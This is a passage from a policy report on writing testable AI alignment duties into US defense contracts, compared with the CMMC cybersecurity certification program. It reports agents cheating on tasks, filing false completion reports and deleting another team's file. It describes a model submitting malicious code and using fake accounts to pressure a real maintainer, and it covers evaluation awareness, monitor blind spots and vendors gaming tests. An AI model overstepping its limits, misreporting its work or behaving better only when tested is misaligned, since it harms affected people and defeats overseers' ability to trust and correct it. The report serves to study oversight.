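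For a limit of 1 percent, p is 0.01. Since 0.99^298 is just over 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just under it, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For a limit of 0.01 percent, the tester needs about 30,000. Dividing three by the failure rate limit gives the approximate number of runs. A demonstration of 30 flawless runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

The right limit on the rate of false reports depends on how much DoD uses the model. With 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean 100 false reports a day, and 0.01 percent would mean one.

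A test that allows no failures can reject a vendor's model even if it meets the limit. A model that fails in 0.8 percent of runs meets a 1 percent limit, but it has only about a 9 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To show that the model is under the limit, the tester has to count failures over roughly 5,400 runs by the usual approximation, or closer to 7,000 by a stricter exact method. Even then, the model has only about an even chance of passing, because it might fail more often than usual during the test. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 19,000 runs.

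DoD can reduce this problem by setting the limit well above the failure rate it expects from a good model and by allowing a small number of failures. For example, 473 runs with at most one failure support the same 1 percent claim as 299 clean runs. A model that fails in 0.1 percent of runs would pass the longer test about 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the shorter one. The contract should also limit the number of attempts, since a vendor that could retake the test indefinitely would eventually pass with almost any model near the limit.

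These numbers are valid only if the tasks are typical of what the military will ask for and the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. The runs also have to be independent, and five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five different tasks.

### What current tests measure

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

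OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Even a small test can detect a gap that large, so DoD could use results like these to exclude the worst models. Enforcing a contractual limit is harder. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If its contract set a limit of 5 percent, neither Anthropic nor DoD could tell from this result whether the model met it. Assuming this is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. When a model's true rate is close to the limit, it can take thousands of runs to determine whether the model complies.

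The ranking also changes with the kind of misbehavior. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A contract that required a good "alignment score" would therefore have to specify which failures count and how to weight them.

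Even for one kind of failure, the rate depends on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, under three different prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent of runs to 8.5 percent when the prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still got passing results by cheating under the strictest prompt. A prompt against cheating increased cheating in four models.

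A vendor might therefore cut its measured cheating rate by three quarters with a stern prompt, and much of the improvement could disappear if DoD's users wrote ordinary ones. The contract should require testing with the instructions that DoD will use in practice. Kouremetis's numbers also work out to one run per model on each task and prompt. This is enough to compare prompts across 22 models, but 23 runs without cheating would show only that a model's cheating rate is below about 12 percent.

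Testers also have to recognize failures. People can't read thousands of long logs, so testers often use another AI model as a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this in a July 2026 study of cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in the study cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, which is precise enough for a contract. But it warned that its monitor may miss cases, so the true rates could be higher. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes its cheating figures as a record of what its tool detected rather than an absolute claim about any model.

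This matters most near a contractual limit. If a monitor catches 80 percent of failures, a model with a measured failure rate of 0.9 percent actually fails in about 1.1 percent of runs. A vendor that chose its own monitor would benefit from one that misses failures. DoD should therefore name the monitor in the contract and check it against a set of runs with known failures.

### When the test stops resembling use

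A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, may behave differently in real use. Running more tests does not fix this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate would be 0.5 percent. After 5,400 runs, a tester could wrongly report, with great confidence, that the model misbehaves in under 1 percent of real tasks.

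Some of the best recent evidence comes from an accident during a July 2026 test, in which AISI asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

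Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

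After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be. But with all 16 edits, it went on to attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

DoD therefore can't rely on the easiest test, asking a model which actions would be wrong. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where their own answers indicated that attacking would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

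The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model detecting that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because of test awareness.

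This is a serious problem for any duty that requires a particular result. Even with access to the models' full reasoning, which few buyers have, AISI's researchers could not get a reliable answer for one of the leading models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8 percent, but that figure alone can't show whether the model rarely cheats or is good at recognizing tests.

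Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated to justify attacking them, often on weak grounds. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use these files too. Some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. DoD could adopt a scoring rule that counts failures regardless of what the model wrote about whether the situation was real. Otherwise, a vendor could use these remarks to excuse many of its model's failures.

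Updates are a simpler problem, but they come quickly and can leave a test result out of date. AISI published its study, which covers GPT-6 Astra in a separate set of scenarios, on October 23, 2026, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 25 days later. DoD can't assume that the next update will improve a model's behavior, though it may well do so. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, and Opus 5.5 in only 4.1 percent. JSP 936 requires new tests of both old and new behavior whenever an AI is updated. A DoD contract could require the same and let DoD keep the old version until the new one passes.

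Frequent retesting makes a rule that allows no failures even harsher. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has only about a 3 percent chance of passing twelve monthly 299-run tests in a row. It would make more sense to follow one failed retest with a larger test than with an immediate penalty.

An integrator such as Palantir may also give the model new tools, write its instructions or train it further, so that DoD receives a system the lab never tested. New tools can make new harms possible, such as deleting another team's files. Further training can change how the model behaves. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. An integrator that rewarded a model for reports that looked complete might unintentionally undo the lab's alignment work.

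A test can also overstate the danger of the delivered product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers models with their cyber safeguards off, and AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance with them on. Under JSP 936, staff who rely on tests from a different system must analyze and mitigate the differences. It would be better to run the acceptance test on the finished system and make the integrator responsible for the result. The lab would still have to notify the integrator of changes and provide enough access to investigate failures.

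If the work is classified, the lab may not be able to see the tasks at all. It might test an image-searching model on commercial photographs that look quite different from the military's, and it can't report failures it doesn't see, so DoD would need its own testers with security clearances. JSP 936 similarly warns that MOD teams may have to build extra assurance capacity if suppliers' evidence falls short.

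DoD has one advantage over the lab here because, if it keeps full logs, its staff can pick 299 completed tasks at random from real work and check each one against the model's report. The random choice makes the sample resemble real use, and the model has no artificial test to recognize. At an hour per task, the check would take one person about seven and a half weeks. It would catch only failures that a reviewer can spot in the logs, and only after the model has acted, so it is better suited to false reports than to irreversible actions.

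### What DoD could write today

DoD could write a precise process duty now if the contract specified the model version, tools, instructions, number of runs and monitor, all of which affect the result. An outside tester should keep the tasks secret, as Gray Swan does, so vendors can't train on them. The tester also needs access to the model's reasoning. AISI and Anthropic had to agree on terms for sharing unredacted transcripts, and AISI is now giving METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate review. DoD should secure such access before it signs, when it has the most leverage.

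A disclosure duty can also be precise if it lists the events a vendor must report, such as the model taking an action its operator had prohibited, instead of relying on a phrase like "concerning behavior". The required tests would then generate much of the information the vendor has to disclose.

DoD could also set a required result on a fixed test, such as no more than one false report of completion in 473 runs. A clear number would help if DoD later had to prove in court that a vendor's statement was false. But the vendor would be promising only a test score, so DoD would need to check random samples of real work to find out whether the model did as well in use. Those checks are practical for a limit of 1 percent. For a limit of 0.01 percent, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 tasks, which at an hour each is more than 14 years of work for one person. An automated test could cover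 that many runs, but its result would depend on the monitor and on whether the model detected that it was being tested. DoD would therefore have the weakest evidence about rare failures, which matter most when a model supports lethal targeting.

For risks that tests can't measure well, DoD may have to rely on a safety argument, known as a safety case. The contract can set when the argument is due, list the claims it must support, and require a new one after an update or a failed check. S. 4656 would already require DoD to document known limitations, failure modes and assumptions before high-consequence uses, and a safety case would link these to evidence. However, the contract can't define in advance how convincing the argument has to be.

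No one can yet write a testable duty that a model be aligned in the full sense, including when nobody is watching. DoD could require this in a contract, but it would struggle to prove that any vendor had failed to comply.

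## How cybersecurity certification of defense suppliers was built and then suspended

DoD has spent about ten years trying to make suppliers prove that they protect its sensitive information. This program is the closest precedent for certifying AI models through defense contracts. Cybersecurity is easier to check than alignment, because an inspector can see whether a company's network has the required protections. Even so, in July 2026 DoD suspended the part of the program that would have sent independent inspectors to tens of thousands of suppliers.

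### A clause, a list and a score

Under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, suppliers must safeguard certain defense information on their own computers and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Most of this information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but which a law or government policy still requires people to handle carefully. Engineering drawings for a missile part are a typical example. Suppliers must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements that includes a written security plan and multi-factor authentication, where a password alone isn't enough to log in.

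At first, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024) recounts that the cybersecurity requirements became mandatory in 2017, and that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found they lacked many controls, including some of the most basic. DoD then began to rate its confidence in each assessment as low if the supplier had assessed itself, medium if officials had reviewed the supplier's security plan and interviewed it, and high if they had checked its systems on site.

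Each assessment produces a score, which goes into a DoD database called the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). Every supplier starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much the gap matters. Suppose a machine shop has no multi-factor authentication (five points), installs security patches late (five), gives staff more access than they need (three) and doesn't lock idle screens (one). It loses 14 points and scores 96, although it meets 106 of the 110 requirements.

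Because requirements are weighted, a score can fall below zero. A supplier that met no requirements would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible result. A supplier could meet 87 requirements and still score −5 if each of the 23 it missed were worth five points. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), DoD's own assessors gave LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, a score of −170.

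Before CMMC, a supplier had to have a cybersecurity score on file, but there was no minimum score. Suppliers usually calculated their own scores, and some reported far higher ones than they deserved.

### From announcement to contract clause

DoD decided to require proof before awarding a contract. It announced CMMC in 2019, and under the first version most suppliers would have needed an on-site inspection before they could win work. DoD didn't have enough inspectors for this, so it planned to use private firms called C3PAOs (certified third-party assessor organizations).

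Suppliers objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected more fundamentally to letting private assessors decide who could bid on government contracts, which he considered the government's job. DoD suspended its pilot projects in November 2021, according to the Federal Register, and moved to a simpler version with three levels instead of five. Schoemaker reports that the number of suppliers needing an outside audit fell from 221,286 to 78,085.

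The Department of Defense (DoD) published the final program rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), on October 15, 2024. It defined the levels and assessments, but DoD needed a second rule to put them into contracts. That rule took effect on November 10, 2025, about six years after DoD announced the program. The table summarizes the resulting design, as described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

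| Level | Information to protect | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for public release | 15 basic ones | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or a C3PAO, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | The same 110, plus some from a stricter NIST list | DoD's own assessment center |

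An "affirming official" at the supplier must also confirm in SPRS that the company still complies, both after each assessment and every year in between. If a Level 2 supplier misses its yearly affirmation, its assessment lapses. Subcontractors must also post results and affirmations, according to the Federal Register (2025).

DoD planned to introduce the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in four phases. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 began in November 2025. Phase 2, in November 2026, would have added assessments by third-party organizations (C3PAOs) for Level 2 contracts. Level 3 assessments would have followed a year later, and by November 2028 all DoD contracts would have included CMMC requirements. These dates applied to new solicitations, so a supplier without a certificate would not have lost its existing contracts when Phase 2 began.

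### One contractor's path through Level 2

Suppose the machine shop wants to bid on a missile part under the Phase 2 rules. The contracting officer has entered Level 2 with an outside assessment as the required level in the clause.

The shop first works out which of its systems are covered by tracing the drawings from the email server to the engineers' laptops, the backup drive and the cutting machines. If it can keep the drawings on a few computers, separate from the rest of its network, it will have much less to protect. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits C3PAOs, did this to prepare for its own assessment by setting up a separate area in a Microsoft cloud built for government work. The cutting machines count as "specialized assets". The shop must document and manage them, but the assessor will only spot-check them.

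The shop also needs to know what its outside providers do. If a provider stores the drawings in the cloud, that service has to meet a federal security baseline. The Cyber AB complains that companies get too little guidance on whether a provider counts as a cloud service.

The shop then has to put the protections in place and document them. NIST breaks the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives, and the shop needs evidence for each one that applies. The Cyber AB hired an outside company to help, wrote a security plan and many policies, and paid for a mock assessment before the real one.

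When the shop is ready, it hires a C3PAO from an online marketplace. The assessor examines the shop's systems and records and uploads the results to a DoD database. A supplier can receive conditional status with a score of at least 88, but only if the remaining gaps are minor, which in most cases means requirements worth one point. The shop would fail despite its score of 96 because its gaps in logins, patches and staff access are not minor, so it must fix those first. If only the screen locks were missing, it would score 109 and have 180 days to fix them.

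After the shop's official signs the affirmation, the contracting officer can find the shop's status in SPRS and award the contract. The status lasts three years, during which the shop has recurring work that the Cyber AB lists as including weekly log reviews and quarterly checks of who has access. If the shop's network changes significantly, it needs another assessment.

### The suspension of Phase 2

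In a 2026 review, GAO recommended that DoD identify outside factors that could significantly affect CMMC and plan for them, and DoD agreed. According to Secureframe, one of the risks GAO had raised was that the program depended on private assessors to meet demand.

On July 13, 2026, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. Contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments. They must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next extend or amend them.

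The announcement, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs", a severe shortage of assessors and complex regulatory timelines. DoD wants more suppliers, but DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested the policy would drive many out. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Davies also connected the decision to Hegseth's plan to rebuild American industry.

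Suppliers must still comply with the clause, meet the 110 requirements, report their scores, affirm their compliance every year and report incidents within 72 hours. A supplier that lies about its compliance still risks a False Claims Act case, and DoD can send its own assessors to selected companies. But most suppliers will again assess their own compliance with no outside check.

Some large contractors had set their own requirements. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked its suppliers for proof of certification by July 30. Secureframe notes that DoD's July memo does not require main contractors to drop such requirements. The defense company Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyers before canceling an assessment. An AI company that resells a lab's model could similarly keep asking the lab for test results after DoD stopped requiring them, if the reseller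 saw a risk to its own business.

DoD gave a reform task force 60 days to review the program and asked the industry for comments. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the seven questions DoD asked. Most are about cost and burden, but one is whether self-assessments improve security in practice. DoD received over 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses may not represent the whole industry, because companies facing a large bill under Phase 2 had the most reason to reply.

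Many responses concerned DoD's inconsistent marking of CUI. Because of it, suppliers don't always know which files they have to protect, and main contractors sometimes impose Level 2 on subcontractors that will never see any CUI. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, wanted DoD "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements". Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

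By October 27, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Department of War's CMMC page describes the program as paused in Phase 1 and gives no date for resuming Phase 2. The levels and assessments are part of federal regulations, so a lasting redesign would probably need another rulemaking, as the Cyber AB expects.

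Civilian agencies may also do without third-party certification. In June 2026, the officials who maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) proposed requiring nearly every federal contractor to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). Secureframe reports that contractors would attest to their own compliance, and agencies would check it through ordinary contract administration, without separate assessors.

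### Outside inspectors or continuous security

The Cyber AB argues that DoD can only trust its suppliers, inspect them itself, or have somebody else inspect them. DoD tried trusting them and found that they misreported their compliance, even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. DoD's own assessors do good work, but the Cyber AB considers it infeasible to build a government team large enough to inspect the whole industry, which leaves private assessors.

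The Cyber AB has an interest in this conclusion, since it is the only body that accredits those assessors. But it reports, believably, that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the mock and official assessments that followed. The staff who check a company's security are often also responsible for it, so every gap they report may look like their own failure. An AI lab's safety team would be in a similar position if it had to tell management that a model due for release had failed a test.

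MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that works for the government, had already called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for enforcing the clause. After the suspension, former DoD chief information officer Katie Arrington also opposed loosening the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, 2026). About 2,000 suppliers had obtained Level 2 certificates by August 2026, which the Cyber AB presents as a sign that the program works. That number is good evidence that suppliers can pass, but it doesn't show whether they suffer fewer break-ins than suppliers that assessed themselves.

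Davies objects that an assessment describes a company's security on one date, while attackers keep changing their methods. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said, as quoted in SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform*. Davies also told DefenseScoop that CMMC covers only data and does nothing to make a production line resilient. A supplier could protect every drawing and still be unable to deliver parts after an attack on its machines.

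The objection to one-off checks is sound, but it is a poor reason to prefer self-assessment, because a supplier assessing itself at Level 2 also does so only every three years, with a signed affirmation in between. Suspending Phase 2 removed the outside inspector without making the checks more continuous. Continuous checking would need something like automatic reports from suppliers' networks, and someone at DoD would have to read them.

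### The proposal to do the same for AI

Schoemaker, a US Air Force major, wrote the 2024 paper during a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It argues that the government should enforce AI standards through contracts, as it did with cybersecurity, and learn from what went wrong there. The government awards over $760 billion in contracts a year, and companies that change their practices to win them often make the same changes for their commercial customers.

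The first lesson is to match requirements to risk. OMB's guidance at the time would have imposed the same minimum practices on an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line as on an AI system that guides a missile. Schoemaker wanted more categories, with audits reserved for the riskier ones, because auditing everyone is expensive. Officials also need training before they have to enforce requirements. The cybersecurity requirements became mandatory in 2017, but DoD did not formally establish training for its staff until 2020.

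Schoemaker prefers FedRAMP's use of assessors to CMMC's. Under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, a private assessor examines a single cloud product and writes a report, and the government decides whether to approve the product. This addresses Kendall's objection and requires fewer audits. AI is also usually supplied as a product, so the assessor could examine one system instead of a supplier's whole company. This argument is good for a narrow product, such as a program that recognizes vehicles, but weaker for a general-purpose model with hundreds of uses.

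The paper also recommends contracts that require vendors to report AI incidents. Schoemaker notes that a cyber incident usually involves an attacker, whereas an AI system can cause harm while doing what its users bought it for. Because there may be no break-in to find, a vendor can't rely on its security staff to notice every AI incident.

Events since 2024 have been mixed for this plan. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order it built on, and OMB replaced its guidance that April. The 2026 defense act, like the plan, ties the depth of AI assessments to risk, and the pending Senate bills would create the reporting duty. But seven months after that act pointed DoD to CMMC as a model for AI security, DoD suspended the outside assessments that distinguished CMMC from the earlier self-reporting.

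### What carries over to alignment

The contract clause is the easiest part of the cybersecurity program to copy for AI. DFARS 252.204-7012 refers to a NIST list of 110 requirements, so DoD didn't have to write them into every contract. An AI clause could refer in the same way to DoD's planned assessment framework for AI models, but DoD would have to decide which version applies. It still holds suppliers to Revision 2 of the NIST list, although Revision 3 exists. Using an older version does limited harm in cybersecurity, because measures such as multi-factor authentication stay useful for years. Alignment tests would go out of date much faster, since vendors can train their models on old tests.

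The CMMC clause does not apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which companies sell to DoD in the same form as to the public. DoD should not copy this exception in alignment requirements. A lab might use it to argue that its standard model needs no alignment evidence because DoD buys the same version as everyone else.

DoD could post a score for each model in SPRS, which would help a public official compare two vendors. But the 110-point score is calculated by subtracting points for unmet requirements. That method depends on each requirement being either met or not, with partial credit in a few cases, and on suppliers knowing how to recover lost points. The machine shop can regain five points by turning on multi-factor authentication, but a lab has no such reliable fix for a model that files false reports. The official would also learn more from separate failure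 rates for each kind of misbehavior than from one combined number.

The yearly affirmation would also work for AI if the official affirms something a person can know. A lab executive can truthfully affirm that the company ran the required tests on the version it delivered, reported every result and disclosed the incidents it found. No executive could know that the model behaves well when nobody is watching, so affirming that would provide little assurance. The lab should also submit an affirmation for each new version it delivers.

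The biggest difference is that security experts know many measures that make a break-in less likely, even if they can't promise that a company with a score of 110 will never suffer one. No comparable list exists for alignment, where following 110 steps would not reliably produce a model that pursues what its users intend. DoD could still require protections around the model, such as complete logs, narrow permissions and a separate program that checks the model's reports. An assessor could inspect these much as a C3PAO inspects a network, and they would help even if the model were unreliable.

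Inspection also works differently for AI models. A company may tidy up before a cybersecurity assessor arrives, and its staff may follow the rules more carefully that week, but its login system does not detect the assessment and change how it works. The assessor can also read the settings directly and check months of old logs. With an AI model, the assessor has to rely mostly on test results, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, can distort them. Schoemaker does not discuss this problem, and FedRAMP offers no solution to it, because a cloud service doesn't behave better during an audit.

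A machine shop's network may change little during the three years its CMMC certificate lasts. If a lab updated its model every two months, a certificate of the same length would cover 18 versions, and the assessor would have tested only one. CMMC already requires a new assessment after a significant change, and almost every AI update could count as one. An alignment certificate should therefore name the exact version tested and lapse when the vendor replaces it. Small updates should need only a shorter set of tests, so that the vendor isn't always waiting for an assessor.

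## How suppliers can pass without meeting the purpose of the rule

Even a certificate tied to one exact version of a model is only as reliable as the check behind it. Suppliers can formally satisfy a requirement without achieving its purpose, which critics call compliance theatre. Some of this is fraud, but much of it isn't. A supplier may misread a requirement, and a buyer may approve a product despite doubts because its staff already rely on it. Most documented cases come from cybersecurity, so their implications for AI are largely inferred.

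### Scores that nobody checks

The easiest way for a supplier to pass is to give itself a good score. LOGZONE, the Alabama contractor that government assessors scored at −170, had given itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That score stood for more than two years, until DoD's assessors reviewed the company in 2024. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that LOGZONE's settlement resolved only allegations, with no finding of liability.

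The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered ten contractors, one of them only for a security incident. Seven did not enforce multi-factor authentication, seven did not enforce strong passwords, and six were slow to fix known weaknesses. The auditors didn't use a statistical sample, so these numbers don't show how common such failures are across the industry.

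One contractor's system administrator acknowledged that the contract required multi-factor authentication, but said it caused financial hardship for small businesses and wasn't standard among them. Another contractor thought that strong physical security at its building made multi-factor authentication unnecessary. People who reason like this could give their company a good score without feeling that they were lying.

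DoD could not correct them because its contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before or after they awarded a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved protected information. The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits from 2018 to 2023, one of them about AI data and technology, that repeatedly found this lack of verification. The audits covered 29 contractors, while 12,075 contractors had DoD contracts worth at least $1 million at the time of the 2019 audit. As of October 2023, 24 of the recommendations about oversight were still open, some after four years.

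A contractor could also comply by having a plan to implement a requirement, even before it had put any protections in place. Contractors' posted scores were also often out of date. In a 2026 industry survey reported by MeriTalk, only 60 percent of respondents said they had a current score, though 96 percent were confident that their posted score would hold up under review.

A lab that understated its model's failure rate would be less likely to be caught than a contractor that inflated its cybersecurity score, because checking a low failure rate takes hundreds of runs, while an inspector can see in a minute whether a login requires a second factor.

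### Covering less

A supplier can also comply fully in one part of its business and leave the rest out of the assessment. This is often sensible, for example when the machine shop moves its missile drawings to a few separate computers. It becomes compliance theatre when engineers email the drawings to colleagues outside the protected area and the assessor looks only inside it.

Sometimes the government itself limits which contracts a rule covers. In September 2020, DoD issued a rule requiring contracting officers to verify that contractors had implemented the cybersecurity requirements. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, the rule covered only contracts awarded or extended after November 30, 2020. A five-year contract signed in October 2020 could have run to its end without the check. S. 4656, the Senate bill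 on AI incident reports, would avoid this gap by adding its clause to existing contracts.

For AI, the equivalent is choosing easy scenarios. Suppose DoD asks a lab to test whether its model reports image searches truthfully. The lab could report accurate figures from tests on small batches of clear photographs, which the model can always finish, so it never has an unfinished search to lie about. The lab could also improve its results by writing stricter instructions than DoD's analysts will use, as Kouremetis's audit showed.

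The lab might do this without meaning to mislead. Its staff may not know what military work looks like, and easy tasks take less work to write and score. DoD could avoid the problem by taking the tasks from its own records of use, including searches that were too large to finish.

### Certificates that outlast the product

The Cyber AB still had to keep its network secure after DoD's assessors approved it. The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) describes how new equipment, cloud services or software can change the boundary that the assessors examined, or create entry points that nobody monitors. The organization must also keep its diagrams and inventories up to date. A company that neglects this work may hold a valid certificate for a network that has changed since the assessment.

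DoD had a similar problem with whole computer systems in the 1980s. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, appeared in 1983 and became a DoD standard in 1985. It sorted systems into classes by how well they protected information. A system in class C2 had to identify each user, let users restrict access to their files, and record who did what. In 1987, a national policy known as "C2 by '92" gave federal agencies five years to provide C2 protection on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information.

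Government evaluators couldn't keep up with the market. They studied each product's design and tested it, which often took years, while vendors kept releasing new versions. Each rating covered only the version and configuration the evaluators had examined. Few products had a rating when the deadline came, and agencies went on buying ordinary commercial systems without one.

Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, three years after the deadline and two months after Microsoft released the next version, NT 3.51. The rating applied only to a computer with no network connection. An agency that wanted a rated system therefore had to buy an outdated version and give up networking.

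AI labs update their models much faster than Microsoft updated Windows in 1995, so a slow evaluation would leave DoD with the same choice. A lab might also test one version and ship another. Something similar happened outside defense in April 2025, when a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It was different from the model Meta had released to the public, and LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to people.

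No contract depended on that ranking. Under a defense contract, the swap could be harder to notice, because a lab that serves its model from the cloud can change the model without delivering anything new. DoD would need the version number in its logs and some way to confirm that number.

### Preparing for the assessor

Suppliers put a lot of work into matching what assessors look for. The Cyber AB admits to conducting some exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", including risk assessments written around the keywords that assessors wanted. It considers most of the required documentation a burden that doesn't reduce risk much. These criticisms are believable because they go against the organization's interest in defending the assessments.

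At worst, suppliers can fake the demonstration. ProPublica reports that a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, was indicted for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that the employee told others to conceal the true state of the system during demonstrations to outside assessors. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

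A lab that knows the test tasks can train its model to behave perfectly on them, but the good behavior may not carry over to other tasks. This can also happen by accident, when published test tasks end up in the text the lab collects for training.

A rule against training on test failures would be hard to write because labs also fix their models this way. Suppose a model reports an unfinished search as complete, and the lab trains it on 10,000 similar cases. The model may have learned to be truthful about unfinished work in general, or only to recognize searches that look like the test. It would pass the old test either way, so DoD would need new tasks that the lab has never seen to find out which it learned.

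### Assessors who work for the supplier

Under FedRAMP, cloud companies hire and pay the firms that assess their products. ProPublica investigated how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism that they didn't want to raise with their clients or put in their official reports.

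Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says its system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its expectations. But FedRAMP's use of private warnings suggests that it didn't trust assessors to put all their doubts in writing.

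Suppliers also hire their own assessors under CMMC, so it matters which firms are authorized to do the work. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The Cyber AB was supposed to verify that each firm had a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, but it had not done this properly for any of the 11. For employees, it accepted any business email address that matched the firm's usual format, even though someone who had left the firm might still have had a working address.

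The Cyber AB had not verified that the quality control lead was certified at four of the firms. Its chief executive said it had not strictly enforced this rule because it didn't think quality control leads needed technical skills. DoD had explained the rule to the Cyber AB only verbally. The Cyber AB also had no signed code of conduct on file for two firms, possibly because it lost the documents when it changed computer systems.

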